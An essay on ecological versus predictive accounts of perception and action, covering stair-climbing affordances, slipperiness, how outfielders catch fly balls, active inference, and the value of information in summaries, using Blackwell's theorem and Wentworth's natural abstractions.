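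Edibility, unlike ripeness, depends on who is eating. Thrushes eat holly berries, which make people ill. The same red light reaches both, and each has to combine it with something learned or inherited about its own digestion. Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that no law of optics contains this information. The thrush may still eat the right berries without inferring anything, if its ancestors that pecked at red berries did better than those that didn't.

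When people walk into a closed glass door, Gibson explains, the light shows them the edges of the doorway and a view that opens up normally as they approach. A little dirt or a reflection would have revealed the glass. If the glass is perfectly clean and reflects nothing, the same light reaches the eye whether the door is open or shut. The mutual information between the light and the state of the door is then zero, so inference from that light would do no better than direct perception.

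People avoid walking into most glass doors because they notice a handle or a frame, or because they know what sort of building they are in. Fodor and Pylyshyn can describe this as background knowledge, but Gibson could describe the handle as further information in the light, which people have learned to notice. The only case that clearly favours Fodor and Pylyshyn is one where someone remembers the door but sees no sign of it, and that person seems to be relying on memory rather than sight.

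Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk (1960) produced the opposite error with a device called the visual cliff, a drop covered with a sturdy sheet of glass. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not go out onto it. Touch indicated a solid surface while light indicated a drop, and the infants trusted the light. James Gibson called this misinformation, because the pattern that normally goes with a dangerous edge was present without the danger. Large sheets of clear glass were rare for most of human history, so trusting the light was usually safe.

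Slippery floors are a worse case, because slippery surfaces are common in nature and often give no reliable warning. The physics of standing on a slope is simple. A person standing still on a slope of angle θ will slide unless

μ > tan θ

where μ is the coefficient of friction between their soles and the ground. On a 10-degree ramp they need a μ of at least 0.18. They can see how steep the ramp is, but μ depends on the sole, the floor and anything between them, such as a film of water or oil. The same floor may be safe in rubber soles and treacherous in socks.

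Friction is hard to see because a large change in it may produce little or no change in the light. A thin layer of clear ice, for example, can make a road look merely wet. The difficulty is not that friction is a relation between two things, since riser height divided by leg length is also a relation, and people see it well.

In a survey reported in *Why walkers slip* (Joh, Adolph and colleagues, 2006), 91 per cent of respondents said they would use shine to identify slippery ground. In three further studies, people looked at surfaces that varied in gloss and paint colour, from different distances and in indoor and outdoor light. They rated how shiny and how slippery each surface looked, and judged whether they could walk on it. The ratings were somewhat related to actual friction, but colour, distance and lighting also strongly affected them, although none of these changes how slippery a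 floor is. *Why walkers slip* concludes that people rely on shine to judge slipperiness but should not.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that light specifies whether ground is safe to walk on. Turvey and colleagues need an unbroken chain of laws, but no visible property of the floor is reliably connected with friction. The people in the survey seem to do what Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, inferring a probable use from a visible quality by a rule of thumb. But the rule is poor, and better reasoning from the same light could improve on it only a little. Walkers can instead get information about friction through their feet, either by touching the floor with a foot or by treading carefully and correcting a slip as it happens.

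### Where the 0.88 comes from

Light carries information about height and leg length much better than it carries information about friction. Suppose someone across the hall photographs a woman standing next to the stairs. The riser and her legs are at about the same distance from the camera, so anyone who sees the picture can measure the ratio of riser height to leg length, as long as the edges are sharp. The viewer can be in another country and doesn't need to be able to climb stairs.

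The person abroad won't find the boundary in the picture. If the photographer varied the riser height from 0.80 to 0.95 of the woman's leg length, the image would change smoothly throughout, including at 0.88. To place the boundary there, the person would have to know how human legs bend, or have seen enough people attempt high steps to notice where they start using their hands.

Warren's formula shows how much the highest climbable step depends on the climber's proportions. If the knee were halfway down the leg, the lengths of the thigh and lower leg would cancel out in the formula, and the highest step would be one full leg length instead of 0.88. A climber with those proportions could get up a step that the woman couldn't, even if their legs were the same length and the same light reached them both from the stairs.

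## Can action be guided without predicting its outcome?

A baseball outfielder has about four seconds before a high fly ball comes down, and spends most of them running. The fielder could predict where the ball will land and run there, or could run so that the ball's image moves in a certain way, without knowing the landing point until the ball arrives. If the second method works, at least some skilled action doesn't require predicting its result, which weakens the case for explaining concepts by their use in prediction.

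*Embodied Cognition is Not What You Think it is* describes a predictive account in which fielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle and use them to simulate its flight internally. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, Chodosh and colleagues thought that real fielders such as Willie Mays look at the ball, predict the landing point, run there at full speed and wait.

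McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, point out that fielders tend to catch the ball on the run instead of arriving early. They also run into walls while chasing balls they can't reach. Both habits are odd if fielders know where the ball will land.

### Chapman's result

The physicist Seville Chapman proposed the alternative in 1968. Suppose a ball leaves the bat at the height of the fielder's eyes, flies straight towards the fielder without air resistance, and returns to eye height after *T* seconds. Its height above eye level at time *t* is

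*y* = ½*g* *t*(*T* − *t*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball's horizontal speed is *u*, it lands at a distance *uT* from the bat. A fielder who stands at a distance *D* from the bat sees the ball at an angle α above the horizontal, and the tangent of that angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder:

tan α = ½*g* *t*(*T* − *t*) / (*D* − *ut*)

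If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, *D* equals *uT*, so the bottom of the fraction is *u*(*T* − *t*). The factor (*T* − *t*) then cancels:

tan α = (*g*/2*u*) *t*

So the tangent grows at a constant rate at this position and no other. The tangent starts at zero, so to grow at a constant rate *k* it must equal *kt*, which requires ½*g*(*T* − *t*) = *k*(*D* − *ut*) at every moment of the flight. When *t* reaches *T*, the left side is zero, so *D* must equal *uT*.

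Take a ball that sets off at 20 metres per second upward and 20 metres per second forward, and round *g* to 10. It stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres away. Three fielders who stand still see these values of tan α:

| Time | 70 m from the bat | 80 m from the bat | 100 m from the bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

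For the fielder at 80 metres, the tangent rises by 0.25 every second. At 70 metres it rises faster and faster, because the ball will pass overhead. At 100 metres the rise slows down, because the ball will drop in front. A fielder can tell which way to run from whether the rise is speeding up or slowing down.

Keeping the rate constant while running also brings the fielder to the ball. The horizontal distance between them is *y*/tan α. When the ball comes back to eye height, *y* is zero, so if the fielder has kept tan α rising steadily until then, the distance must be zero. The fielder at 100 metres can do this by running forward at 5 metres per second. After two seconds the ball is 20 metres up and 50 metres away, so tan α is 0.40, and it keeps rising by 0.20 every second until the catch. The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed, the strength of gravity or where the run will end.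 Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

The last step of the argument holds for any flight, as long as the fielder can run fast enough. This matters because air resistance makes real balls drop more steeply than Chapman's. McLeod and Dienes (1996) questioned the relevance of analyzing ideal flights to real catching, but the fielders they filmed did keep the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) reports that other researchers have found support for the strategy in dogs that catch Frisbees and in mobile robots.

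A fielder using this strategy can ignore the landing point, which is the same for everyone in the stadium, and use the acceleration of tan α, which differs between fielders because it depends on where they are and how they are moving. A spectator with a good view could calculate this acceleration for any fielder, but would have little reason to, because it matters only from that fielder's moving position.

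### Straight lines and impossible flights

McBeath and colleagues doubted that fielders could use Chapman's strategy, because people are poor at judging acceleration by eye. They are much better at noticing whether a line is curved. McBeath and colleagues therefore proposed that fielders run so that the ball's image travels in a straight line across the background. If β is the ball's sideways angle from home plate, where the batter stands, the fielder keeps the ratio

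tan Ψ = tan α / tan β

constant, where Ψ is the slope of the image's path. This would explain why outfielders find balls hit straight at them harder to catch than balls hit to one side. A ball coming straight on has no sideways motion, so its image can't curve.

They ran two small experiments, each with two college students with some outfield experience. In one, a tower camera filmed the students running 2 to 15 metres to catch balls launched from about 50 metres away. In 28 successful catches of balls that didn't come straight at them, 71 per cent of the running paths curved as the straight-image theory predicted, and 75 per cent varied in speed as it predicted. Only 3 per cent showed the constant speed that they took Chapman's strategy to imply. In the other experiment, the fielder carried a camera on one shoulder. Over 27 catches, a straight line accounted for a median of 96 per cent of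 the variation in the slope of the ball's path.

But the shoulder camera also showed tan α rising at an almost constant rate, as Chapman's strategy predicts. A straight line accounted for a median of more than 99 per cent of its variation. The curved running paths are evidence only against a version of the strategy in which the fielder also stays exactly level with the ball sideways. McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006) added a separate rule for sideways running, based on how fast the fielder has to turn to keep looking at the ball. A simulated fielder following both rules took paths that they could not distinguish from those of real fielders.

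To separate the theories, researchers needed a ball that didn't fly the way real balls do. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren, the psychologist behind the stair-climbing experiments, made one in virtual reality in 2009. Eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams took part, wearing head-mounted displays (Brown University, 2010). They ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the experimenters recorded the positions of their heads and gloves.

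The experimenters changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, giving it a physically impossible trajectory. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), the players tracked the ball continuously and ran forward or backward to cancel its optical acceleration, as Chapman's strategy requires. If they had already computed a landing point, they should have kept heading for it. If they had been keeping the image on a straight line, they would also have had to change their sideways running to restore the ratio.

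Real balls can also fly strangely when a batter hits them almost straight up, because their spin can bend the path into a loop. *Paradoxical popups* shows that a fielder who followed the optical strategy would run one way and then have to turn back, much as professional players sometimes do. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because someone who predicted an ordinary flight would also go wrong.

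A fielder can't tell from Chapman's strategy whether a ball is catchable, which is the affordance. In the example above, a fielder who starts 100 metres from the bat has to average 5 metres per second, and one who starts at 112 metres has to average 8. If both have a top speed of 7, only the first can make the catch, yet both see the tangent slowing down and both should run forward. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined whether people judge catchability by adding their top speed and acceleration to the strategy, and concluded that they don't.

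The fielder must also close the glove at the right moment. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee proposed that people time such actions with a quantity called tau, τ = θ/θ̇, where θ is the angular size of an approaching object and θ̇ is the rate at which it grows. An object of width *s* at distance *z*, approaching at speed *v*, has θ ≈ *s*/*z* and θ̇ ≈ *sv*/*z*², so τ ≈ *z*/*v*, the time until it arrives. If a ball's image is one degree wide and growing by half a degree per second, the ball is two seconds away, whatever its size. But tau is accurate only when the object approaches the eye directly at a steady speed. A ball dropped from five metres above the eye takes one second to arrive, and halfway through the fall tau is 0.75 seconds, although only 0.5 seconds remain. Tau is also of little use early in a long flight, because the image of a distant ball grows too slowly.

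### The reply from prediction

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) argue that the two kinds of theory are compatible. They treat catching as a decision problem in which an agent gets noisy observations of the ball and chooses the movements that do best on average, given a model of how balls fly. In their model, the four main strategies in the literature are optimal when the catcher has time to keep watching the ball. If the flight is short compared with the catcher's reaction time, or the observations are noisy relative to the randomness in the ball's motion, the best policy is to run to a predicted landing point instead.

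*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives exact solutions for a simpler task, pursuing a target that moves at a constant velocity. Here too, the best policy depends on what is penalized. It is mostly predictive if the pursuer is penalized only for effort, but shifts towards heading for the target's current position if time spent far from the target is penalized as well.

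Both results show that a good predictor might choose to act without a forecast, but not that a fielder's brain contains the model used to derive the policy. A player could learn the same policy by trial and error over years of practice. Some theorems prove that capable agents must contain world models, but they concern agents that can achieve many different goals, and catching is just one.

Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, looked for a difference between the two kinds of control by simulating two walkers trying to intercept a moving target. The online walker acted only on what it currently perceived, turning to keep the target in a constant compass direction. The model-based walker kept a running estimate of where everything was and updated it with each observation. When there was little noise, they could adjust either walker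 to reproduce the other's average path, so average paths under those conditions can't reveal which method people use.

They then delayed the walkers' perception by 100 or 200 milliseconds and added realistic amounts of noise to perception and movement. The model-based walker still got within arm's reach of the target at least 75 per cent of the time, but the online walker began to fail after a slight increase in noise. Straub and Rothkopf conclude that people, who intercept things reliably despite noise and delay, probably have some kind of internal model. However, their online walker reacted to each noisy reading with no memory of earlier ones. Averaging the last few readings would reduce the effect of noise without a model of the target, though it would add delay. The simulations therefore support the idea that people keep some record of the recent past more strongly than the idea that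 they simulate the target.

### Catching under a different gravity

Chapman's strategy makes no use of the strength of gravity, whereas a fielder who predicts a landing point needs to know it. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, used this to separate the theories. They had people in virtual reality run to intercept soccer balls launched from 40 metres away, under normal gravity and under gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker, and analysed the results for eleven of them. In their predictive model, the flight time that an observer estimates at launch is

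*T* = 2*s*γ̇ / (*g*θ)

where *s* is the ball's width, θ its angular size and γ̇ the rate at which it climbs in the observer's view. The ball's distance is *s*/θ, so *s*γ̇/θ is its upward speed, and a ball that goes up at speed *w* comes back down after 2*w*/*g* seconds. Someone who assumes normal gravity when it is really 10 per cent stronger will therefore overestimate the flight time by 10 per cent.

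The participants' paths changed with gravity in the way this model predicted. A simulated runner using McLeod, Reed and Dienes's two rules produced a different pattern, even after Aguado and López-Moliner gave it extra adjustable settings. The best fit came from assuming that people weighted normal gravity at about 19 per cent and the simulated gravity at 81 per cent, meaning they had mostly but not completely adapted to what they saw. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. They pressed too early for larger balls, which is hard to explain if they relied on tau, since tau is the same for balls of any size.

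Aguado and López-Moliner explain the earlier virtual-reality result by noting that their model and the optical strategy predict almost the same paths under normal gravity. This explanation is less convincing for the flights that Fink, Foo and Warren altered, because a ball that no longer falls as gravity requires should mislead someone who relies on gravity. Participants in the 2025 experiment also ran shorter distances than most outfielders do, because every ball landed three metres from where they started.

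The winning model isn't much like Chodosh's Willie Mays either. It updates its estimates continuously as the runner moves, and the participants kept their eyes on the ball more than 90 per cent of the time while it was visible. Aguado and López-Moliner also think that people might get the effect of knowing about gravity from a combination of optical quantities, without representing gravity internally. The remaining disagreement is about whether the fielder's current movements depend on an estimate of where and when the ball will land.

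### When the target disappears

A person who steers by a model of a target's motion can continue after the target vanishes, but a person who relies on current information cannot. Zhao and Warren (2017), in *Intercepting a moving target*, had ten people walk to intercept a bar that moved at 0.6, 0.8 or 1 metre per second in virtual reality. After two and a half seconds, the bar stayed clear, became blurred to one of four degrees, or disappeared.

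People intercepted the slowest bar accurately even when they could no longer see it, because they had already turned onto the right path. With faster bars, they fell further short as the blur increased, and stopped up to about a metre short when the bar vanished. As long as they could see even a faint blur, they kept turning more for faster bars. Once the bar had vanished, they walked almost straight on, although a lasting model of its motion should have let them keep turning.

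However, the bar was out of sight for about four seconds, a long time to keep up an accurate simulation. Zhao and Warren admit that their results would also fit a model that people constantly update and that fades quickly without new information. They prefer an explanation without a model, and complain that the model-based hypothesis "verges on vacuous" unless its supporters specify how accurate the model is and how long it lasts.

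In a 2015 review, Zhao and Warren found a similar pattern in other tasks. People who look at a target and then walk to it blindfolded do about as well as sighted walkers up to 9 metres, but become much less consistent at 12 metres or more. Drivers who changed lanes normally in the light failed to straighten the car when they finished the manoeuvre in the dark. The review concluded that people normally control their actions with current information and fall back on cruder strategies, such as remembering where something was, when they have to.

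Over shorter gaps, people do better than this suggests. In *Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012), 24 people used a mouse cursor to try to intercept a fly ball on a screen. The ball disappeared for between 750 and 1,250 milliseconds, and in some flights it moved as if gravity had vanished or doubled. People who had never seen such flights made errors consistent with assuming normal gravity while the ball was hidden. Those who had previously watched the altered flights in full partly allowed for the change. So people can use what they have learned about how things fall to extrapolate for about a second, which is long enough for a fielder to glance at the outfield wall.

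### Predictions that an agent makes come true

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. In active inference, a version developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent can reduce an error either by changing the prediction or by acting so that the input matches it. A fielder who uses Chapman's strategy fits this description easily. The fielder expects tan α to rise steadily, and when the rise slows, running forward removes the error. The philosopher Andy Clark discusses the fly ball in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) and argues that a predictive brain can use strategies that need little computation, like this one, whenever they are reliable enough.

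To choose between several courses of action, the agent gives each one a score called its expected free energy, and prefers the lowest. For a course of action π, the score is

*G*(π) = −E[ln *P*(*o*)] − E[information gain]

where E stands for the average over the outcomes *o* that the agent expects from π, and *P*(*o*) is high for outcomes that it wants. The first term favours getting what it wants and the second favours finding things out. A walker who reaches a floor that may or may not be icy might therefore begin by touching it with one foot. The touch makes no progress across the floor, but if ice is as likely as not, it can provide up to one bit of information.

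In active inference, an affordance is an expected result of action. A ledge affords sitting if the agent's model predicts that the agent would end up seated if it lowered itself onto the ledge. The affordance therefore depends on the agent's model, whereas Gibson's closed glass door affords a collision whatever anyone expects. Supporters of active inference can still distinguish the result an agent expects from the result it would get, but only the result it would get is an affordance in Gibson's sense.

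Ecological psychologists also object that the theory changes the meaning of "prediction". A weather forecaster who predicts rain and gets sunshine revises the forecast, but a fielder who "predicts" a catch keeps the prediction and runs harder when the ball drifts away. The fielder's prediction works as a goal. In the same sense, a thermostat set to 20 degrees "predicts" a room temperature of 20 degrees and turns on the heating to reach it.

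Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld, who accept much of Friston's mathematics but interpret it in ecological terms, made a related point in 2018 using two pendulum clocks. If the clocks hang from the same beam, their swings gradually synchronise. The same mathematics can describe each clock as inferring the state of the other, though no one thinks clocks form hypotheses. If "inference" and "prediction" require no more than this, then the fielder does predict, and Gibson had no reason to deny it.

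Supporters of active inference can answer that their models also contain forecasts in the ordinary sense. An agent that compares courses of action has to estimate the results of some it will never take, as when a fielder decides whether to go for the ball or leave it to a teammate. This answer is convincing for such decisions but much less so for the run itself, where the fielder only needs to keep correcting an error that is already visible.

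Even the real forecasts in these models are mostly about the agent's own sensations after its own actions, such as the smack of the ball in the glove. Wentworth's argument concerns what people can predict about things many steps away, and in baseball the person who has to do this is often not the fielder. When a fly ball goes up, a runner on base has to decide whether to run, because the runner must go back if the fielder catches it. To decide well, the runner has to judge whether that fielder can reach the ball, given their speed and starting position. Like the parent who keeps track of what a baby can climb, the runner needs a concept indexed to someone else's actions to make a prediction, even if the fielder can make the catch without predicting anything.

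## How much does an agent lose by acting only on what travels far?

To measure how much an agent loses by ignoring some information, decision theorists compare how well the agent can expect to do with and without that information. A baserunner, for example, loses nothing by ignoring the colour of a fielder's socks but will be out more often if he ignores the fielder's speed. The same comparison shows how much an agent would lose by keeping only the far-travelling information about a thing.

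### Measuring the loss

Let *X* be the full state of something nearby, *S* a summary of it, and *u*(*a*,*X*) the payoff from taking action *a* when the state is *X*. The value loss is how much worse an agent does on average when it acts on *S* instead of *X*:

value loss = E[ maxₐ *u*(*a*,*X*) ] − E[ maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*,*X*) | *S* ] ]

E stands for an average. In the first term, the agent sees the full state and takes the best action for it. In the second, it sees only the summary and takes the action with the highest average payoff over the states consistent with the summary.

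An invented climber faces the eight equally likely step heights from earlier, 10 to 45 centimetres, and can manage all of them except the highest. Getting up scores 1 point, falling loses 5, and staying at the bottom scores 0. If the climber knows the exact height, they climb seven times in eight and average 0.875 points. They do just as well if they know only whether the step is 45 centimetres high, so that summary has no value loss.

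Suppose instead that the climber knows only whether the height is in the lower or upper half of the range. They will climb the lower steps and refuse the upper ones, because they would lose half a point on average by trying an upper one. They average 0.5 points, so the value loss is 0.375. Yet this summary contains one bit of information about the height, compared with only 0.54 bits for the summary that singles out the highest step.

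Value loss is never negative, because no action an agent chooses from the summary can beat the best action for the actual state. The loss is the average of these shortfalls, so it is zero exactly when some rule that uses *S* alone picks a best action in every state that can occur. "Climb unless the step is 45 centimetres high" is a rule of this kind.

Philosophers have a similar result about gaining information. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when the one based on less is also correct relative to its own evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a proof that an agent who can make an observation for free never expects to do worse by observing before acting. The agent expects to do better unless the same actions are best whatever the observation shows. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows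 that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a close forerunner of this argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved a similar result in a note he never published.

### Goals that are far away

One of Hosiasson's examples was a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town, where the pictures will come out only if the weather is fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful trip gains 100 points and a wasted one loses 40. On Saturday evening the air pressure at home is equally likely to be high or low. Fine weather follows high pressure 80 per cent of the time and low pressure 20 per cent.

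When the pressure is high, going is worth 72 points on average. When it is low, going would lose 12 points on average, so the photographer stays at home. Over both cases, the photographer averages 36 points, compared with 30 for someone who always goes without checking the pressure. If pressure is the only thing about the air at home that helps predict Sunday's weather in the town, a photographer who knew the position of every molecule in the house would still average 36. Knowing Sunday's weather for certain would raise the average to 50, but the photographer can't learn that from anything in the house.

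The general result concerns an agent whose payoff depends only on its action and on some distant variable *Y*, so that we can write it as *v*(*a*,*Y*). Let *S* = *f*(*X*) be a summary of the kind that Wentworth defines in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, which contains all the information in *X* that is relevant to things far away. Then *X* and *Y* are independent given *S*, and someone who knows the full state assigns the same probabilities to *Y* as someone who knows only the summary. For every action *a* and every state *x*,

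E[ *v*(*a*,*Y*) | *X* = *x* ] = E[ *v*(*a*,*Y*) | *S* = *f*(*x*) ]

The two people therefore rank the actions in the same order. The action that looks best from the summary is also best given the full state, so the value loss is zero. This still holds if the agent influences *Y*, provided that the effects of each action depend on *X* only through *S*.

The proof holds whatever the agent wants *Y* to be. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell proved a general version. If an agent replaces its data with a sufficient statistic, which keeps everything the data reveal about a quantity, it can do equally well on every decision problem about that quantity. This supports the claim that a mouse with different aims would still want to know where the cat was. Two agents that care about the same distant things can use the same summary, even if one wants rain and the other wants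 sunshine.

Real summaries are rarely perfect, but small omissions do limited damage. For a choice like the photographer's, which has no effect on *Y*, suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and let *I*(*X*;*Y*|*S*) be the number of bits about *Y* that the summary leaves out. The value loss is then at most

√( 0.35 × *I*(*X*;*Y*|*S*) )

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result showing that a small amount of information can make only a small difference to probabilities. If the pressure left out a hundredth of a bit of information about Sunday's weather, an agent would lose at most 6% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs, or about 8 points for the photographer.

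*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general test for whether an observation could be worth having. It represents a decision as a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. An observation is worthless if the agent's action and its other observations together block every path from that observation to the payoff. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. The example assumes gender has no effect on grades, so the university can ignore gender but not high school.

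Everitt and colleagues also proved that no test that uses only the diagram can do better. If any path stays open, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the observation valuable. This needed a separate proof because an observation can be related to the payoff without changing which action is best. For plans with several decisions, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) applies a similar test repeatedly, since removing one worthless observation can make another worthless.

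*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) shows that counting the steps between each fact and the payoff in such a diagram isn't enough to rank the facts by value. Two variables can be ranked when the agent's decision affects neither of them and one separates the other from the payoff, as air pressure separates the molecules from the weather.

### A scratch and a lock

An open path can arise because the goal concerns a local detail. Suppose one of the fourteen steps in a staircase has a deep scratch, and a restorer has time to polish only one. Someone sending instructions from another town knows the number and height of the steps but not which one is scratched, so their instructions will be right one time in fourteen. If polishing the right step is worth 1 point, the value loss is 13/14, or about 0.93.

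Wentworth could answer that anyone who cares about the scratch can go and look at it. That answer works less well when the goal is far away but reaching it depends on local detail.

Imagine a courier who has to collect a letter from a locked house and deliver it to another town. The goal concerns only where the letter ends up. The lock has five pins, each cut at one of six depths, and it turns only if the key lifts all five to the right height. If all the settings are equally likely, there are

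6⁵ = 7,776 settings, or log₂ 7,776 ≈ 12.9 bits

From across the street, the courier can see the house, the door and the keyhole. The light reaching the courier would be the same for all 7,776 settings of the pins, so it contains no information about their depths. If the courier has a machine that can cut any key but only one blank, they will get in one time in 7,776. If the letter is worth 1 point, they lose 0.9999 of a point on average by not knowing the setting.

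The proof for distant goals fails here because the action works through the lock. The depths of the pins have no effect on the other town until the courier tries a key, and then they determine whether the letter arrives. Wentworth raises a general form of this problem in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, asking whether a summary should keep what is relevant in any possible case or only what is relevant after averaging over other variables. A summary that averaged over all cases would leave out the pins, because in most cases nobody is trying to cut a key.

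The loss isn't proportional to the number of missing bits. A courier who knew four of the five pin depths would have 10.3 of the 12.9 bits but would get in only one time in six. Learning the fifth depth would add the last 2.6 bits and let the courier in every time. The loss also depends on the courier's other options. If someone answers the doorbell nine times in ten, the loss falls to a tenth of a point, even though the courier knows no more about the pins. If the courier already has the right key, the loss falls to zero, because turning the key is the best action whatever the depths are.

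Defenders of Wentworth's account can reply that agents use summaries at several scales, and that the courier can attend to the pins on reaching the door. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of people describing the same computer by its electrons, its voltages or its logic.

### The key as a copy

Wentworth can also reply that the information about the pins is redundant. The pins are invisible from the street, but the key has the same five depths cut into its edge. Anyone who holds the key can measure those depths, and a clear photograph of it could carry all 12.9 bits to another continent.

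If we take the lock and the key as the two observations, the setting meets both conditions for a natural latent. We can work it out from either one alone, and once we know it, the remaining details are independent. For example, we can't learn anything about the grain of the brass in the lock from the scratches on the key. The pair works like the coin and the written record in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. A locksmith can cut a new key to fit the lock if the owner loses the old one, or fit new pins to match the key if the lock wears out. The setting lasts through any number of these replacements, as long as nobody makes a mistake.

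So redundancy can pick out a quantity that a summary based on distance would drop. In a nested series of layers around the lock, the layers beyond the one that contains the last key carry no information about the setting, even though the lock and key share all of that information. This is a point in favour of Wentworth's move from distance to redundancy, and of Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems.

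However, someone has to choose the lock and the key as the two observations. A mind with no interest in doors could find the pair by measuring every piece of metal in the house and looking for matches, since two unrelated settings agree only once in 7,776 times. This would be harder in a city with 100,000 of these locks, because each key would fit about thirteen of them. The shared information is as real as the information in a pair of footprints, but it exists only because a locksmith made the key and lock match for people who wanted to open the door.

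If the owner then loses every key and record, the lock and key no longer provide two observations of the setting. Wentworth could make the setting redundant again by choosing other observations, such as the readings of two locksmiths who probe the same lock. The courier still needs all five depths, and loses as much as before by not knowing them, whichever observations we choose, because the loss depends only on the setting and on what the courier can do.

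### Back to the stairs

The relevant facts about stairs, unlike those about the lock, are visible from a distance. Suppose a friend on the telephone has to tell someone whether to try a staircase. The payoffs are the same as before: 1 point for getting up, a loss of 5 for falling and nothing for staying put. As in the first section, half the steps are high, half the climbers have short legs, and only short-legged people on high steps fall.

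If the friend knew everything, they would approve three climbs in four, for an average of 0.75 points. If they know only the height of the step, they approve the low steps and advise against the high ones, for an average of 0.5, so the value loss is 0.25. The loss disappears if they also know the length of the climber's legs, which is a fact about the world just as the height of the step is.

For a real staircase, the friend also needs to know roughly where Warren's boundary lies. They could learn this by watching almost any group of healthy young adults. So for an ordinary climber, information about the stairs, the body and the relation between them can all travel.

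This answers only whether the information is there. The formula already includes the climber's interests, since *u* rates falling as bad and getting up as good. Value loss shows whether a summary serves those interests, so it gives no reason for an agent with other interests to sort stairs the same way.

### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem shows what a summary would have to contain to serve every goal an agent might later have. The theorem concerns two sources of information about the same state, such as two measuring instruments. Source *B* is a garbling of source *A* if one can produce *B*'s readings from *A*'s, perhaps by adding noise, without observing the state again. According to the theorem, *A* is at least as useful as *B* for every possible set of payoffs exactly when *B* is a garbling of *A*.

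*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem, that a garbled signal *B* is never more useful than the original signal *A*. Someone who has *A* can garble it themselves and then act as they would have acted on *B*. When people pass word down a line about whether a staircase is steep or shallow, each message is a garbling of the one before, so no decision about the stairs gets easier further down the line.

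*Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 essay by the blogger paulom, gives a geometric proof of the converse and applies the theorem to Wentworth's hypothesis. (The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner has almost the same title.) A rule for acting on *A*'s readings gives each action a probability in each state, and we can treat the whole list of probabilities as a point in space. An agent can mix two rules by tossing a coin, so the points it can reach using *A* form a region with no dents or holes.

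If *B* is not a garbling of *A*, the rule "announce *B*'s reading" gives a point outside the region. A flat surface can always separate a region like this from a point outside it, and the tilt of that surface determines a set of payoffs for which *B* is the better source.

*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. When the world has only two possible states, such as fire or no fire, the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. With more states, many pairs of sources can't be ranked overall, because each is better for some purpose.

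Mutual information can't settle those cases. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, a system has three states. One action earns a point in state 1, the other earns a point in state 2, and neither earns anything in state 0. The agent can choose a measurement that gives about 0.66 bits of information about the state or one that gives about 0.31. It averages 3/8 of a point with the more informative measurement and 1/2 with the other. Much of the extra information is about whether the system is in state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference.

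A summary sufficient for every possible payoff must therefore distinguish every state. Suppose a summary treats two states *x* and *x*′ as the same. We can always invent an agent that earns a point for identifying which of the two has occurred, and that agent will sometimes fail if it has only the summary. A summary of the courier's lock that served every purpose would have to distinguish all 7,776 settings, and a summary of a litre of air would have to describe every molecule.

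The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one smaller summary over another of the same size. There are 127 ways to sort the eight step heights into two groups, including the seven cutoffs but also odd ones, such as putting 10, 25 and 40 centimetres in one group and the rest in the other. As paulom points out, every grouping is the best one for some set of payoffs, and of any two groupings with the same number of groups, each is better than the other for some payoffs. If any goal is possible, "low enough for this infant" is neither a better nor a worse concept than any other two-way grouping.

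### Limits on goals and on memory

A theory of shared concepts therefore has to limit what agents want or what they can store. The result for distant goals limits what they want, since it covers only agents whose payoffs depend on *Y*. *Natural Abstraction* shows that if all payoffs concern one system, there is a smallest summary that is at least as good as any other for every payoff. But agents with different goals can again prefer different summaries if they don't have room to store all of it.

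When memory is limited, an actor can also need different information from a predictor. In paulom's example, a safe has a five-bit password, one of 32 possibilities, and explodes if anyone enters the wrong one. An agent that can remember only one yes-or-no answer can use it to remember whether the password is exactly 00000. It will then open the safe one time in 32 and leave it alone otherwise. Remembering one digit of the password would not be enough to risk an attempt.

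That answer contains only 0.2 bits of information about the password. An agent that only wanted to predict the password, not open the safe, would do better to remember a digit, which contains a full bit.

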